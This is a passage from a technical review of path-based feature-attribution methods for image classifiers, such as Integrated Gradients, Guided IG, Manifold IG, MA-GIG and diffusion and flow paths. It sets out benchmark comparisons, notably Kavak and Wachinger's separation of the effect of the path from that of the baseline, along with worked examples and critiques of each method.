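The most direct evidence concerns how attribution maps look to people. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, estimated manifolds for handwritten characters, small photographs, chest X-rays and retina scans, and found that an attribution map tends to make more visual sense to people when more of it lies in the manifold's tangent space. An earlier version of the paper, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), describes a user study in which participants who were told nothing about attribution methods looked at maps for handwritten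 digits. They judged the tangent part of a map more structured than the part at right angles to it. These results concern the finished map, not the images along the path, and a map that people find structured may still misrepresent the network.

Dimmed photographs may not be so foreign to a classifier. In the 2016 dimming experiment, the network's output for most photographs was much the same at a fifth of their brightness as at full brightness, although similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients. Some training procedures also vary image colours at random, as Kavak and Wachinger did when they adapted classifiers to pets and flowers.

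A more basic problem is that gradients can mislead even at realistic images. The model $F=100(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)$ outputs 0 everywhere on the circle of realistic images, so no amount of realistic data would reveal that it depends on the pixels. Yet a path along the circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives the two pixels attributions of −100 and 100. Realistic training data constrain how the output changes along the manifold, but each pixel's derivative also depends on how the output changes away from it. Because the model is additive, every other path between these two images gives the same attributions.

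### Shortest curves in a latent space

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates the manifold with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Because the decoder is trained to produce realistic images, a path through the latent codes should decode to a series of plausible images.

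A straight line between two codes need not be the most direct route, because the decoded picture may change quickly in one part of the latent space and slowly in another. Manifold IG therefore measures a latent curve $z(t)$ by how far the decoded image moves in pixel space:

$$L=\int_0^1\lVert J_g(z(t))\,z'(t)\rVert\,dt,$$

where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the decoder. The shortest curve under this measure is a geodesic. If the picture changes ten times as fast in one region as elsewhere, crossing that region costs as much as travelling ten times as far around it. The full method has four stages:

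1. Train the VAE on the image set, with black and white images added so that it can reproduce the usual baselines.
2. Pass every image through the VAE and train the classifier on the reconstructions.
3. Encode the baseline and the photograph, and search for the shortest curve between their codes.
4. Decode points along the curve and add up the classifier's gradients times the changes in the pixels.

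In the paper's example of a dog, the area around the nose appears first and the rest of the face grows around it. The classifier's output rises gradually along this path, whereas on the straight line it rises sharply early and then stays flat.

Zaher and colleagues tested Manifold IG on images of pets and flowers. On pets, the largest change in the attributions under small changes to the image was 0.87 for IG, 0.42 for IG averaged over noisy copies and 0.17 for Manifold IG. Infidelity was 7.65 for IG and 1.86 for Manifold IG. They also altered images to make IG produce the attribution map of a different image, as Dombrowski and colleagues had done. With a ResNet-18 classifier on pets, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.48 for IG and 0.91 for Manifold IG.

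The attacks targeted IG's straight-line path, so they don't show how Manifold IG would perform against an attack designed for it. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may exist. Passing an image through the VAE also removes small disturbances, which could account for much of the stability regardless of the path's shape. The method explains a classifier trained on reconstructions, so an existing classifier would have to be retrained first, which Salek and Enguehard consider a practical drawback. The path ends at the decoded copy of the photograph, so completeness applies to the copy's score rather than the photograph's.

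### Guided IG in latent coordinates

Manifold IG's path depends on the images but not on the classifier, so it can still run through regions where the classifier's gradients are steep. Manifold-Aligned Guided IG (MA-GIG) combines a latent space with the greedy rule of Guided IG. It uses an existing VAE and leaves the classifier as it is. Starting from the baseline's code, it repeats these steps:

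1. Decode the current code and compute the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each latent number.
2. Select the latent numbers with the smallest derivatives, for example the lowest 10%.
3. Move them part of the way towards their values in the photograph's code.

The final step goes from the last decoded image to the photograph. At each step, the method multiplies the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel, taken at the current image, by that pixel's change between the current image and the next, and adds the product to the pixel's attribution. Changing one latent number changes many pixels together, and with a perfect decoder the image would stay on the manifold.

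Unlike Guided IG, the published algorithm doesn't exclude latent values that have already reached their targets, so it can keep selecting the same insensitive ones while the others don't move. The final step then has to cover all the remaining distance with a single gradient.

Guidance in latent coordinates can also miss the noise that Guided IG was built to avoid, because large, opposite pixel derivatives can nearly cancel and leave a small latent derivative. In the modified ripple example, $F=x_3+0.01\sin(500(x_1-0.999x_2))$, suppose the decoder sets $x_1=b+c$ and $x_2=b-c$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is at most 0.005, so MA-GIG moves $b$ first, and both pixels brighten together. They get scores of about 2.47 and −2.47, as in IG, whereas Guided IG in pixel space had reduced them to around 0.01.

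Kim and colleagues compared MA-GIG with earlier methods on three networks and three image sets (ImageNet, pets and flowers). The table shows DiffID scores (higher is better), and its last column averages the published results over all nine combinations of network and image set. Enhanced IG, a method from 2020, follows a straight line between the two latent codes.

| Method | ResNet-18, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | Inception-v1, ImageNet | Average of nine |
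|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.287 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.194 | 0.276 |
| Manifold IG | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.160 | 0.267 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.277 | 0.310 |
| MA-GIG | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.328 | 0.368 |

The two methods that only follow the data usually score below plain IG: Enhanced IG does in all nine combinations and Manifold IG in eight. Replacing Enhanced IG's straight latent line with a geodesic doesn't help either, since Manifold IG scores below Enhanced IG in eight of the nine. If unrealistic images were the main source of noise, both methods should have improved on plain IG, so these results count against the off-manifold argument.

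MA-GIG does better than Guided IG in every combination and ranks first in eight, so moving the greedy rule into a latent space clearly raises this score. It is less certain whether realism is the reason. Kim and colleagues measured the perceptual distance from each intermediate image to the final photograph, averaged over 100 ImageNet pictures, and found it lower for MA-GIG than for Guided IG all along the path. But this measures closeness to one photograph, so a realistic picture of another dog would score badly, while a path that reached the photograph early and stayed there would score well.

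Kim and colleagues also tried four VAEs. The one that reproduced ImageNet pictures most accurately, from the image generator Kandinsky 2.1, gave the lowest DiffID with ResNet-18 (0.233, against 0.254 to 0.264 for the others). Across all the image sets and classifiers, the average correlation between reconstruction error and DiffID was 0.41, so less accurate VAEs tended to give slightly better attributions. They suggest that a VAE's fit to the type of image matters more than its pixel accuracy. That may be right, but they didn't test a decoder that changes many pixels together without making realistic images, which would show how much realism contributes.

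The MA-GIG comparison leaves out Blur IG, which needs no generative model. In the Spectral IG tests on ImageNet, Blur IG's DiffID was higher than IG's by 0.153 with ResNet-18 and by 0.086 with VGG-16. MA-GIG's gains over IG in its own comparison were 0.135 and 0.079.

### Shortest curves set by the classifier

Geodesic IG measures path length using the classifier's gradients instead of the decoder's Jacobian, so its path avoids regions with large gradients rather than unrealistic images. Salek and Enguehard approximate this path in two ways, one for data with few features and one for images.

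The first approximation builds a graph from a large set of data points, the baseline and the input, linking each point to its nearest neighbours. Each link's weight is its length times the average size of the gradient along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the chain of links from baseline to input with the lowest total weight. Because the stops are real data points, this version also stays near the data if the points are dense enough. Images have too many dimensions for any realistic number of samples to be that dense.

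The link weights in the graph differ from the distance in the method's definition. A movement that leaves the output unchanged has zero length under the definition, however steep the surroundings, but the graph weights it like any other movement through the same steep region. This steers the search away from such regions, but the theorem about cancelling attributions applies to the original distance.

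For images, Geodesic IG starts from the straight line and adjusts the intermediate points by a statistical optimization. The optimization balances staying near the line against avoiding large gradients, using a weight $\beta$ that the user must tune. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term from a quantity to be minimized, which would draw the path towards steep regions, so the sign is presumably a misprint. The endpoints can also drift, so an extra penalty holds them near the baseline and the input image.

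Salek and Enguehard tested the graph version on two-feature points that form two interlocking crescents. They trained a small network to tell the crescents apart, then measured what share of the points with the largest total absolute attributions the network assigned to the upper crescent. They added up the results over a range of noise levels, so a perfect score would be 0.60 and a random one about 0.30. Geodesic IG scored 0.531, IG 0.487 and Guided IG 0.361. Hiding one feature at a time, which uses no path, scored 0.520.

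This test favours methods whose absolute attributions sum to the change in output, a property Geodesic IG is designed to have. A method that always attributed the whole change to the first feature would rank the points by the network's output and score almost perfectly, even though it ignored the second feature.

The second test used 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and a ConvNext classifier. It hid the pixels with the largest absolute scores and measured the drop in the class probability, averaged over different numbers of hidden pixels. The drop was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.20 for Guided IG. Multiplying the input by the plain gradient, which uses no path, also gave 0.21. Geodesic IG's gain looks substantial, but the results have no margins of error. Geodesic IG is also too slow for most users to repeat the test on thousands of images.

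### Paths between output distributions

Fisher–Rao integrated gradients (FRInGe), which Martino and Tschiatschek proposed in May 2026, defines its path in terms of the network's possible predictions. The path runs from the prediction for the photograph to the uniform distribution, in which every class has the same probability. This distribution serves as the reference, so no one has to choose a baseline image.

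The route is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Taking the square root of every probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the shortest route becomes an arc of a great circle. For example, the arc between a two-class prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and the uniform distribution connects the points (0.949, 0.316) and (0.707, 0.707). Halfway along it, the probabilities are about (0.72, 0.28), compared with (0.70, 0.30) for a plain average of the two distributions.

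FRInGe then finds images that produce these predictions. Starting at the photograph, it targets the next distribution on the arc and computes how to change the pixels to bring the prediction closer. The calculation balances progress towards the target against the overall change in the prediction. Limits on each step keep both the prediction and the image from changing too much at once, and further terms discourage speckled changes. Finally, FRInGe adds up the gradients of the class's logit along the images it visited.

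Completeness holds relative to the last image, whether or not its prediction is actually uniform. A uniform prediction doesn't fix the logit, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the photograph's logits are 9 and 5, the path could end at an image with logits of 0 and 0 or at one with 10 and 10. The attributions for the class with logit 9 would sum to 9 or −1, respectively. Only the smoothness terms and the step limits keep the images realistic.

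On six ImageNet networks, FRInGe improved most clearly on the versions of deletion and insertion that account for the size of the scores. Martino and Tschiatschek describe it only as competitive on ordinary deletion and insertion and on infidelity. A faster version, FRInGe-B, merges all the wrong classes into one.

### Paths through real words

The off-manifold argument is easier to picture for text. A language model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and its input contains only the embeddings of actual words. A straight line from a neutral baseline to the embedding of "good" passes almost entirely through points that don't correspond to any word. Discretized IG bends the path so that its intermediate points lie at or near the embeddings of real words. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a more discrete setting, graphs,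 where there are no straight lines and two points may have several shortest paths between them.

The choice of path matters less for text than the preceding discussion suggests. Users usually want one score per word, which is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. If a review consists of the single word "good", completeness fixes that sum, so every path gives the word the same score. In longer texts, the path can change a word's score only by moving credit between that word and others it interacts with. Stepping through real words also turns the sentence into other sentences along the way, which may be ungrammatical or mean something quite different.

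### Diffusion and flow paths

VAEs often produce blurry pictures, and newer methods use stronger image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a picture in many small steps. A flow model learns a velocity for every image at every moment, and following these velocities turns noise into a picture. Both provide a ready-made path from a meaningless image to a realistic one, although the early part of the path is mostly noise.

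In *Denoising Diffusion Path*, Lei and colleagues (2024) blame part of IG's noise on intermediate images that diverge from the training distribution. Their method, DDPath, generates the intermediate images with a diffusion model. Kavak and Wachinger, writing in November 2026, raise two objections. First, the sampling procedure centres each intermediate image on the photograph and adds randomness and a shift based on the classifier's gradients, but nothing makes the path end at the photograph. Second, the published algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by the changes in the pixels. For the model $f(x)=x$ with baseline 0 and input 0.5, the correct attribution is 0.5, but the algorithm returns 1. DDPath therefore lacks completeness, although its paper claims it. The second objection is decisive for the algorithm as printed, but Lei and colleagues released no official code,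 so it's not clear whether their experiments used the same formula.

DiffIG (2026), by three of the four people behind MA-GIG, generates many paths and averages their attributions. It trains a diffusion model on random schedules that change different latent numbers at different times. A second network steers the model towards paths with a high predicted reward. Kavak and Wachinger point out that this reward is the gap between insertion and deletion confidence, which DiffID also measures in the evaluation. A high DiffID therefore partly reflects how well the steering works.

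The steering matters little. Without it, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best DiffID. With VGG-16 on pets, for example, the score fell only from 0.639 to 0.633. Using more paths helped much more than steering, and picking the single path with the best predicted reward did much worse than averaging. These results weaken the objection that DiffIG scores well because it was trained on the test measure. They also suggest that most of the benefit comes from averaging over random schedules, which would not require a steered diffusion model. Kavak and Wachinger add that DiffIG's faithfulness correlation was close to zero on 370 pet images. This is weak evidence against DiffIG, because the test used absolute attributions, and Guided IG and AGI also scored near zero.

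OTFlowSHAP (March 2026) chooses its paths by optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Here the two distributions are random noise and real images, and the cost of a path is its squared speed added up over time. For a path $\gamma$ from a noise image $x'$ to a photograph $x$,

$$\int_0^1\lVert\gamma'(t)\rVert^2\,dt\;\ge\;\lVert x-x'\rVert^2,$$

and the two sides are equal only if the path is a straight line at constant speed. The cheapest plan therefore pairs noise images with photographs so that the average squared distance is as small as possible, and joins each pair by a straight line. Along that line, the attributions are those of IG with the paired noise image as its baseline. Kavak and Wachinger present this as a formal result for exact optimal transport with squared Euclidean distance. The OTFlowSHAP paper had noted it too.

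A trained flow approximates the optimal plan, so its paths can still curve. These curves are departures from the optimum, so the theory gives no reason to value them. Low transport cost is also a poor guide to attributions. Moving along the same straight line at uneven speed, with position $t^3$ instead of $t$, raises the cost by 80% but leaves every attribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues likewise warn in the Spectral IG paper that the optimality of their path justifies how they build it but doesn't establish that the attributions are faithful.

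OTFlowSHAP's consistency measure checks whether the steps follow the flow's learned velocities, and it gives no information about the classifier either. According to Kavak and Wachinger, the revised OTFlowSHAP paper acknowledges this and calls the measure an internal diagnostic.

The optimal-transport result covers only straight-line distance between pixel values, so curved paths in a VAE's latent space could still help. Kavak and Wachinger compared flow and diffusion paths with straight lines between the same endpoints but did not test Manifold IG or MA-GIG.

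## An experiment that separates the path from the baseline

Generative methods usually replace both the black baseline and the straight path of ordinary IG. Kavak and Wachinger changed these one at a time. They straightened the paths of two image generators, shuffled their baselines between photographs, and finally replaced the generators with random noise. Their benchmark also includes IG and Guided IG with the same black baseline, which allows the best-known model-dependent path to be compared with the straight one.

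### Images, classifiers and measures

The images came from three collections: 1,000 ImageNet photographs (one per class), 1,480 pictures of pets (40 for each of 37 breeds) and 1,020 pictures of flowers (ten for each of 102 kinds). The two classifiers were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. Pairing each collection with each classifier gives six settings. In each setting, the classifier had labelled every test image correctly, and the attributions explain the logit of the correct class.

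Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 attribution methods, by their count, on nine measures. Besides deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and class sensitivity, they used five others:

- Monotonicity correlation and the faithfulness estimate both sort the 150,528 input values by attribution, divide them into 48 groups and replace one group after another. They then correlate the groups' scores with the changes in the output, using ranks for monotonicity correlation and the values themselves for the faithfulness estimate.
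- Pointing accuracy is the share of images in which the highest-scored pixel lies inside the marked object.
- Top-K intersection is the share of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels that lie inside the object.
- Relevance rank accuracy is the same share for as many top pixels as the object contains.

The last three measures need marked objects, which the flower pictures lack, so they apply in only four of the six settings. The other six measures apply in all six, so comparing two methods takes 48 tests.

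Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, show why localization alone isn't enough. On ResNet-50, their maps for two different classes have similarities of 1.00 and 0.98, so the maps hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain. Yet deconvolution's highest-scored pixel falls on the object in 78% of images, compared with 77% for IG on the same network.

### Four matched versions

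One generator was PixelDiT, a flow model with fairly straight paths, and the other was a diffusion model from OpenAI with more curved ones. Running a generator backwards from a photograph gives a series of intermediate images that ends in noise. Kavak and Wachinger used these images to build four versions of a path method:

1. The curved path runs from the recovered noise image through the generator's intermediate images to the photograph.
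2. The straight line connects the same two endpoints.
3. The shuffled version also uses a straight line, but starts from the noise image recovered from a different photograph.
4. The random-noise version uses a straight line from noise drawn without a generator. Each value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, clipped to the pixel range of −1 to 1.

Straightening the path keeps both endpoints, so the attributions still sum to the same total. Shuffling keeps the same baselines and changes only which photograph each one is paired with. All four versions use about 100 steps. The table gives averages over the six settings, or over four for pointing accuracy. Lower is better for deletion and class sensitivity.

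| Version | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation | Pointing accuracy | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model, curved path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.277 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| Flow model, straight line | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.068 | 0.241 | 0.794 | 0.546 |
| Flow model, shuffled | 0.125 | 0.342 | 0.068 | 0.251 | 0.796 | 0.529 |
| Diffusion model, curved path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.231 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
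| Diffusion model, straight line | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.067 | 0.230 | 0.756 | 0.572 |
| Diffusion model, shuffled | 0.127 | 0.342 | 0.066 | 0.252 | 0.776 | 0.549 |
| Random noise | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.245 | 0.806 | 0.527 |

For each measure and setting, Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether the average difference between two versions on the same images was statistically significant, after correcting for the number of tests. The next table gives the number of wins, ties and losses for the version named first.

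| Comparison | Flow model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against curved path | 10 wins, 25 ties, 13 losses | 33 wins, 12 ties, 3 losses |
| Shuffled against own baseline, both straight | 16 wins, 28 ties, 4 losses | 17 wins, 28 ties, 3 losses |
| Shuffled straight line against curved path | 19 wins, 20 ties, 9 losses | 36 wins, 10 ties, 2 losses |
| Random noise against curved path | 23 wins, 20 ties, 5 losses | 40 wins, 8 ties, 0 losses |

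A tie means only that the test found no significant difference, not that the two versions are equally good. With at least 1,000 images per setting, even a very small difference can count as a win.

### Straightening the path

For the diffusion model, the straight line is clearly better. It does better on deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation in all six settings, and its average faithfulness correlation is more than double the curved path's. The curved path does better on three tests, all with the transformer: monotonicity correlation on pets, and top-K intersection and relevance rank accuracy on ImageNet.

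The flow model's results are more mixed than Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that straightening preserves or improves the attributions on faithfulness, localization and class sensitivity. Six of the straight line's ten wins are on class sensitivity and four are on localization. It wins none of the 30 tests on the five faithfulness measures, while the curved path wins 11. Six of those 11 are on monotonicity correlation, which the curved path wins in every setting. The other five are on deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation, with differences of about 0.01 or less. The flow model's curve therefore has a small but real advantage on some faithfulness measures and a disadvantage on class sensitivity.

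When both generators' paths are straightened, their results are almost identical, with deletion scores of 0.137 for both and insertion scores of 0.333 and 0.334. The diffusion model's worse scores must therefore come from the curve of its path, so path shape can matter a good deal. Part of the gap may be numerical error, because a fixed number of steps approximates a strongly curved path less accurately than a straight one. Kavak and Wachinger acknowledge that their comparisons combine the effect of the path with the error of approximating it.

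### Shuffling the baselines

If curvature doesn't explain the improvement over IG, the generator might still help by finding a suitable baseline for each photograph. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, which introduced OTFlowSHAP, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argued that matched baselines and transport paths make attributions more stable and give them a clearer spatial structure.

Shuffling should then make the attributions worse, but it mostly improves them. Deletion improves in all 12 combinations of setting and generator. Across all measures, the shuffled baselines win 33 of 96 tests and the matched ones win seven. Two of those seven are on faithfulness correlation, two on the faithfulness estimate and three on relevance rank accuracy.

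Kavak and Wachinger say this refutes the claim about pairing. It is strong evidence that a photograph's own noise image doesn't make attributions more faithful. It is weaker evidence about stability, because the benchmark omits the usual measure, how much a map changes under small changes to the image. The baselines recovered from these generators may also differ from the ones that exact optimal transport would pair with the photographs.

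It isn't clear why shuffling helps, but the noise recovered from a photograph may still contain traces of the image. If so, pixels whose starting values are close to their final ones would change less along the path and receive less credit, much as dark pixels do with a black baseline.

### Replacing the generator with noise

The random-noise version needs no generator, whereas recovering one baseline from the flow model takes 200 evaluations of a large network. Random noise does better than the flow model's curved path on insertion and class sensitivity in all six settings, and on deletion in four. It does worse in four tests of monotonicity correlation and one of faithfulness correlation. It does no worse than the diffusion model's curved path in any test.

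IG follows a straight line with either a black or a random-noise baseline, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of the baseline. All nine measures improve with random noise. Deletion falls from 0.264 to 0.127, and insertion rises from 0.277 to 0.347. The flow model's curved path scores 0.136 and 0.335, so almost all of its gain over ordinary IG on these two measures is possible without a generator or a curve. In 2020, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* had already treated the baseline as a setting that users need to choose carefully.

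### Sixteen baselines or sixteen paths

A single noise image is an arbitrary starting point, and averaging over several should give steadier scores. Kavak and Wachinger call this Expected Gaussian IG. It draws $M$ independent noise images $x'^{(1)},\dots,x'^{(M)}$ and averages their straight-line attributions:

$$A_i=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x'^{(m)},x\big).$$

The attributions sum to the photograph's logit minus the average logit of the noise images. With $M=16$ and 100 steps per line, the method uses 16 times as many gradients as a single path. The experiment also used the same number of gradients for 16 random paths that all start from one noise image, to test whether averaging over different paths would work as well.

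These stick-breaking paths come from *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (Jeon, Jeong and Choi, 2023). The paper starts from the observation that a ReLU network divides its input space into many regions, each with its own fixed gradient. Two paths between the same endpoints can pass through mostly different regions, so the scores from any single path depend partly on which regions it happens to cross.

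Each path divides every pixel's total change, from baseline to final value, into pieces. The first piece is a random fraction of the total, the second is a random fraction of what remains, and so on. Each piece is applied at a random moment. A concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls the sizes of the pieces. The first piece averages $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the total, which is a half for $\alpha=1$ and an eleventh for $\alpha=10$. As $\alpha$ grows, the path approaches the straight line.

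For the product $x_1x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), one stick-breaking path might give attributions of (0.3, 0.7) and another (0.9, 0.1), but the average over many paths is (1/2, 1/2), the same as IG's. This holds for any product of different features, because the pixels move independently and each has, on average, covered the same fraction of its distance as on the straight line. Averaging therefore doesn't change how IG divides credit for such interactions, but it can still remove noise. In the ripple example, the two pixels no longer rise together, so the slope keeps changing sign and most of the spurious credit cancels.

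Jeon and colleagues reported large gains from stick-breaking paths. On Inception-v3, the insertion score was 0.243 for IG, 0.255 for Guided IG and 0.704 for stick-breaking paths, while the deletion scores were 0.066, 0.061 and 0.051. Their published code defaults to 30 paths of 30 steps with $\alpha=10$, which takes 900 gradients, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

The next table compares one straight line with the two ways of averaging. It also includes a small version of the stick-breaking method, with a budget close to that of the single line. The paths in every column start from the same kind of random noise.

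| Measure | 1 straight line | 9 stick-breaking paths, 1 baseline | 16 stick-breaking paths, 1 baseline | 16 straight lines, 16 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 100 | 99 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| Insertion | 0.347 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.207 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.245 | 0.223 | 0.230 | 0.358 |
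| Faithfulness estimate | 0.373 | 0.344 | 0.408 | 0.550 |
| Pointing accuracy | 0.806 | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| Top-K intersection | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.651 |
| Class sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.527 | 0.613 | 0.545 | 0.400 |

With 1,600 steps each, the 16 baselines beat the 16 paths on the average of every measure. They win 40 of the 48 individual tests, tie 7 and lose 1. The loss is on top-K intersection for ImageNet with the transformer, where the baselines score 0.788 and the paths score 0.823.

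The advantage is much larger on some measures than on others. Using 16 paths from one baseline gives 76% of the improvement in deletion that 16 baselines give over a single line, and 63% of the improvement in insertion. For faithfulness correlation, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, it gives only 3%. It also makes class sensitivity slightly worse than with the single line.

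Kavak and Wachinger conclude that path design is overrated. The 1,600-step comparison shows that new baselines are a better use of extra computation than new paths, but it varies the baselines in one method and the paths in the other. The two small budgets test the path more directly, since both methods use a single baseline and about 100 steps. At these budgets, stick-breaking paths improve deletion and insertion but do worse on the other seven measures. Insertion improves in all six settings, by an average of 0.051, much more than with either generator's curve. The published tests don't compare these two methods, so the statistical significance of the differences is unknown.

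The choice of $\alpha$ may also have made the random paths perform worse. Kavak and Wachinger used $\alpha=1$, which changes pixels in larger jumps than the default of 10. With 100 steps, a typical step is about seven times as long as on the straight line, compared with about three times for $\alpha=10$, and longer steps usually increase the numerical error. But Jeon and colleagues found that low values gave less noise on the object, though with a chequered pattern in the background, so it is hard to say whether a different value would have narrowed the gap.

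### Guided IG against IG

IG and Guided IG both start from black in this benchmark, so comparing their rows isolates the effect of the path. The table also includes Blur IG and the single line from random noise.

| Measure | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | Straight line from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.203 | 0.127 |
| Insertion | 0.277 | 0.261 | 0.302 | 0.347 |
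| Faithfulness correlation | 0.024 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.074 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.220 | 0.245 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.158 | 0.307 | 0.215 | 0.373 |
| Pointing accuracy | 0.709 | 0.820 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Top-K intersection | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.723 | 0.765 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.603 | 0.631 |
| Class sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.530 | 0.527 |

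Guided IG's path improves deletion and faithfulness correlation in all six settings, and the other two correlation measures in every setting except ResNet-50 on flowers. It also raises all three localization measures in all four settings with marked objects. But a faithfulness correlation of 0.062 is close to zero, so the scores are still of very little use for predicting what happens when a random 5% of the input values are replaced.

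Insertion gets worse in five of the six settings, including all four that have marked objects. In those four, the pixels that Guided IG ranks highest lie on the object more often but restore less of the network's confidence. This result may depend on how the test fills in missing pixels, since Guided IG improved insertion on all six networks in Martino and Tschiatschek's comparison, where the test started from a blurred photograph rather than a uniform colour.

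Class sensitivity doesn't change on average, but it improves with the transformer in all three settings (from 0.764 to 0.698 on ImageNet) and worsens with ResNet-50 in all three (from 0.489 to 0.552 on ImageNet). Choosing the path from the gradients therefore makes ResNet-50's maps for different classes more alike.

Replacing the black baseline with random noise improves deletion by 0.137, while switching to Guided IG's path improves it by 0.037. The noise baseline also gives the larger gain on insertion, faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate and class sensitivity. Guided IG's path gives the larger gain on monotonicity correlation and all three localization measures.

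Guided IG ran with the distance limit from its released code, so these results don't apply to the unanchored algorithm. The two methods also approximate the integral with different numerical rules, and the benchmark includes no significance tests comparing them.

### Why the Blur IG row mixes two changes

Blur IG beats IG on deletion, insertion, pointing accuracy and class sensitivity, but it changes the baseline as well as the path. Its baseline is the photograph blurred with a standard deviation of 50 pixels. The benchmark doesn't include IG with a straight path from that same blurred image, which would separate the two effects.

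The way the blur handles the borders also changes the baseline. The program treats everything outside the photograph as black, so blurring darkens the image from the edges inwards. After blurring, a uniformly bright image of 224 by 224 pixels keeps about 95% of its brightness at the centre, about half at the middle of each edge and about a quarter at the corners. Handling the borders differently would give a different baseline and probably different scores.

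### The grey fill and other limits

Several of the faithfulness results may depend on what replaces a removed pixel. Kavak and Wachinger used the average colour of each dataset, partly to avoid the black of IG's usual baseline. For ImageNet, this average is a grey slightly darker than the middle of the brightness range. The random noise is centred on middle grey, close to this fill, so the tests may favour the noise. This is an inference from the set-up, as Kavak and Wachinger didn't test other fills.

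Suppose a model's output equals the brightness of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pixel is dark, at 0.1. With a black baseline, IG gives the pixel a score of 0.1, which is its correct contribution relative to black. The test replaces the pixel with a brightness of about 0.45, which raises the output by 0.35, so the score appears to have the wrong sign. Noise baselines average 0.5, so Expected Gaussian IG gives the pixel about −0.4, close to the −0.35 that would match the test. Averaging 16 noise images also brings the effective baseline closer to grey than a single noise image would, which could explain part of the large rise in faithfulness correlation.

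This concern applies mainly to comparisons between black and noise. It matters less when comparing the four matched versions, which all start from noise, or IG and Guided IG, which both start from black. The concern doesn't affect localization or class sensitivity, because those measures don't replace pixels. Noise also does better than black on both of them.

Expected Gaussian IG with 16 baselines ranks first on seven of the nine measures, excluding the older methods that were run only on ResNet-50. Among its competitors, only the 16 stick-breaking paths used a similar number of gradients. Guided IG has a better relevance rank accuracy (0.662 against 0.651) and nearly the same top-K intersection with about a sixteenth of the steps. The pixel value times the plain gradient, which uses no path, has the best monotonicity correlation, at 0.375. IG, Guided IG and Blur IG might also have improved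 with more gradients, for example by averaging over noisy copies of the photograph.

The experiment covers only generators that work directly on pixels, so it leaves open whether curvature helps latent-space methods such as Manifold IG and MA-GIG. The benchmark also omits AGI and IG2.

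## Comparing the cases: more faithful or only sharper?

The table compares the main alternatives with IG from a black baseline, using results from both the original papers and later retests.

| Method | What sets the path | Baseline | Properties | Clear gains over IG | Losses or no clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | The classifier's gradients | Black, as in IG | Keeps completeness and exact symmetry, loses linearity | Localization on photographs, deletion | Insertion in one benchmark, synthetic data |
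| Blur IG | The photograph | Blurred photograph | Keeps completeness and linearity, loses symmetry | Localization on ImageNet, DiffID | Retina scans, insertion on six of ten networks |
| AGI | The classifier's gradients for wrong classes | Adversarial images | Keeps completeness only with small steps, loses linearity | Insertion in four papers | Deletion in its own paper, insertion in one retest |
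| IG2 | The classifier's hidden features and a reference image | Altered photograph | Keeps completeness except along creases, loses linearity | Localization and insertion in its own paper | Insertion in one retest |
| Manifold IG | A VAE trained on the images | Decoded black image | Keeps linearity, and completeness for the decoded photograph | Stability under small changes | DiffID in eight of nine tests |
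| Flow-model path | An image generator | Noise recovered from the photograph | Keeps completeness and linearity | All nine measures in one benchmark | None against IG, but little or no gain over a straight line from random noise |

Guided IG is the only method in the table that changes only the path, so its results are the clearest evidence there of the path's effect, but they vary by metric. *Strengthening Interpretability* reran the released code on ten ImageNet networks, with 33,000 to 39,000 photographs for each. Guided IG had a higher insertion score than IG on eight of the ten networks (0.160 against 0.135 on Inception-v3, for example). It scored lower than IG on all ten under the softmax information curve based on structural similarity (0.126 against 0.137 on Inception-v3). It also scored lower on all ten under the accuracy information curve, which tracks how often the network classifies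 the partly restored images correctly.
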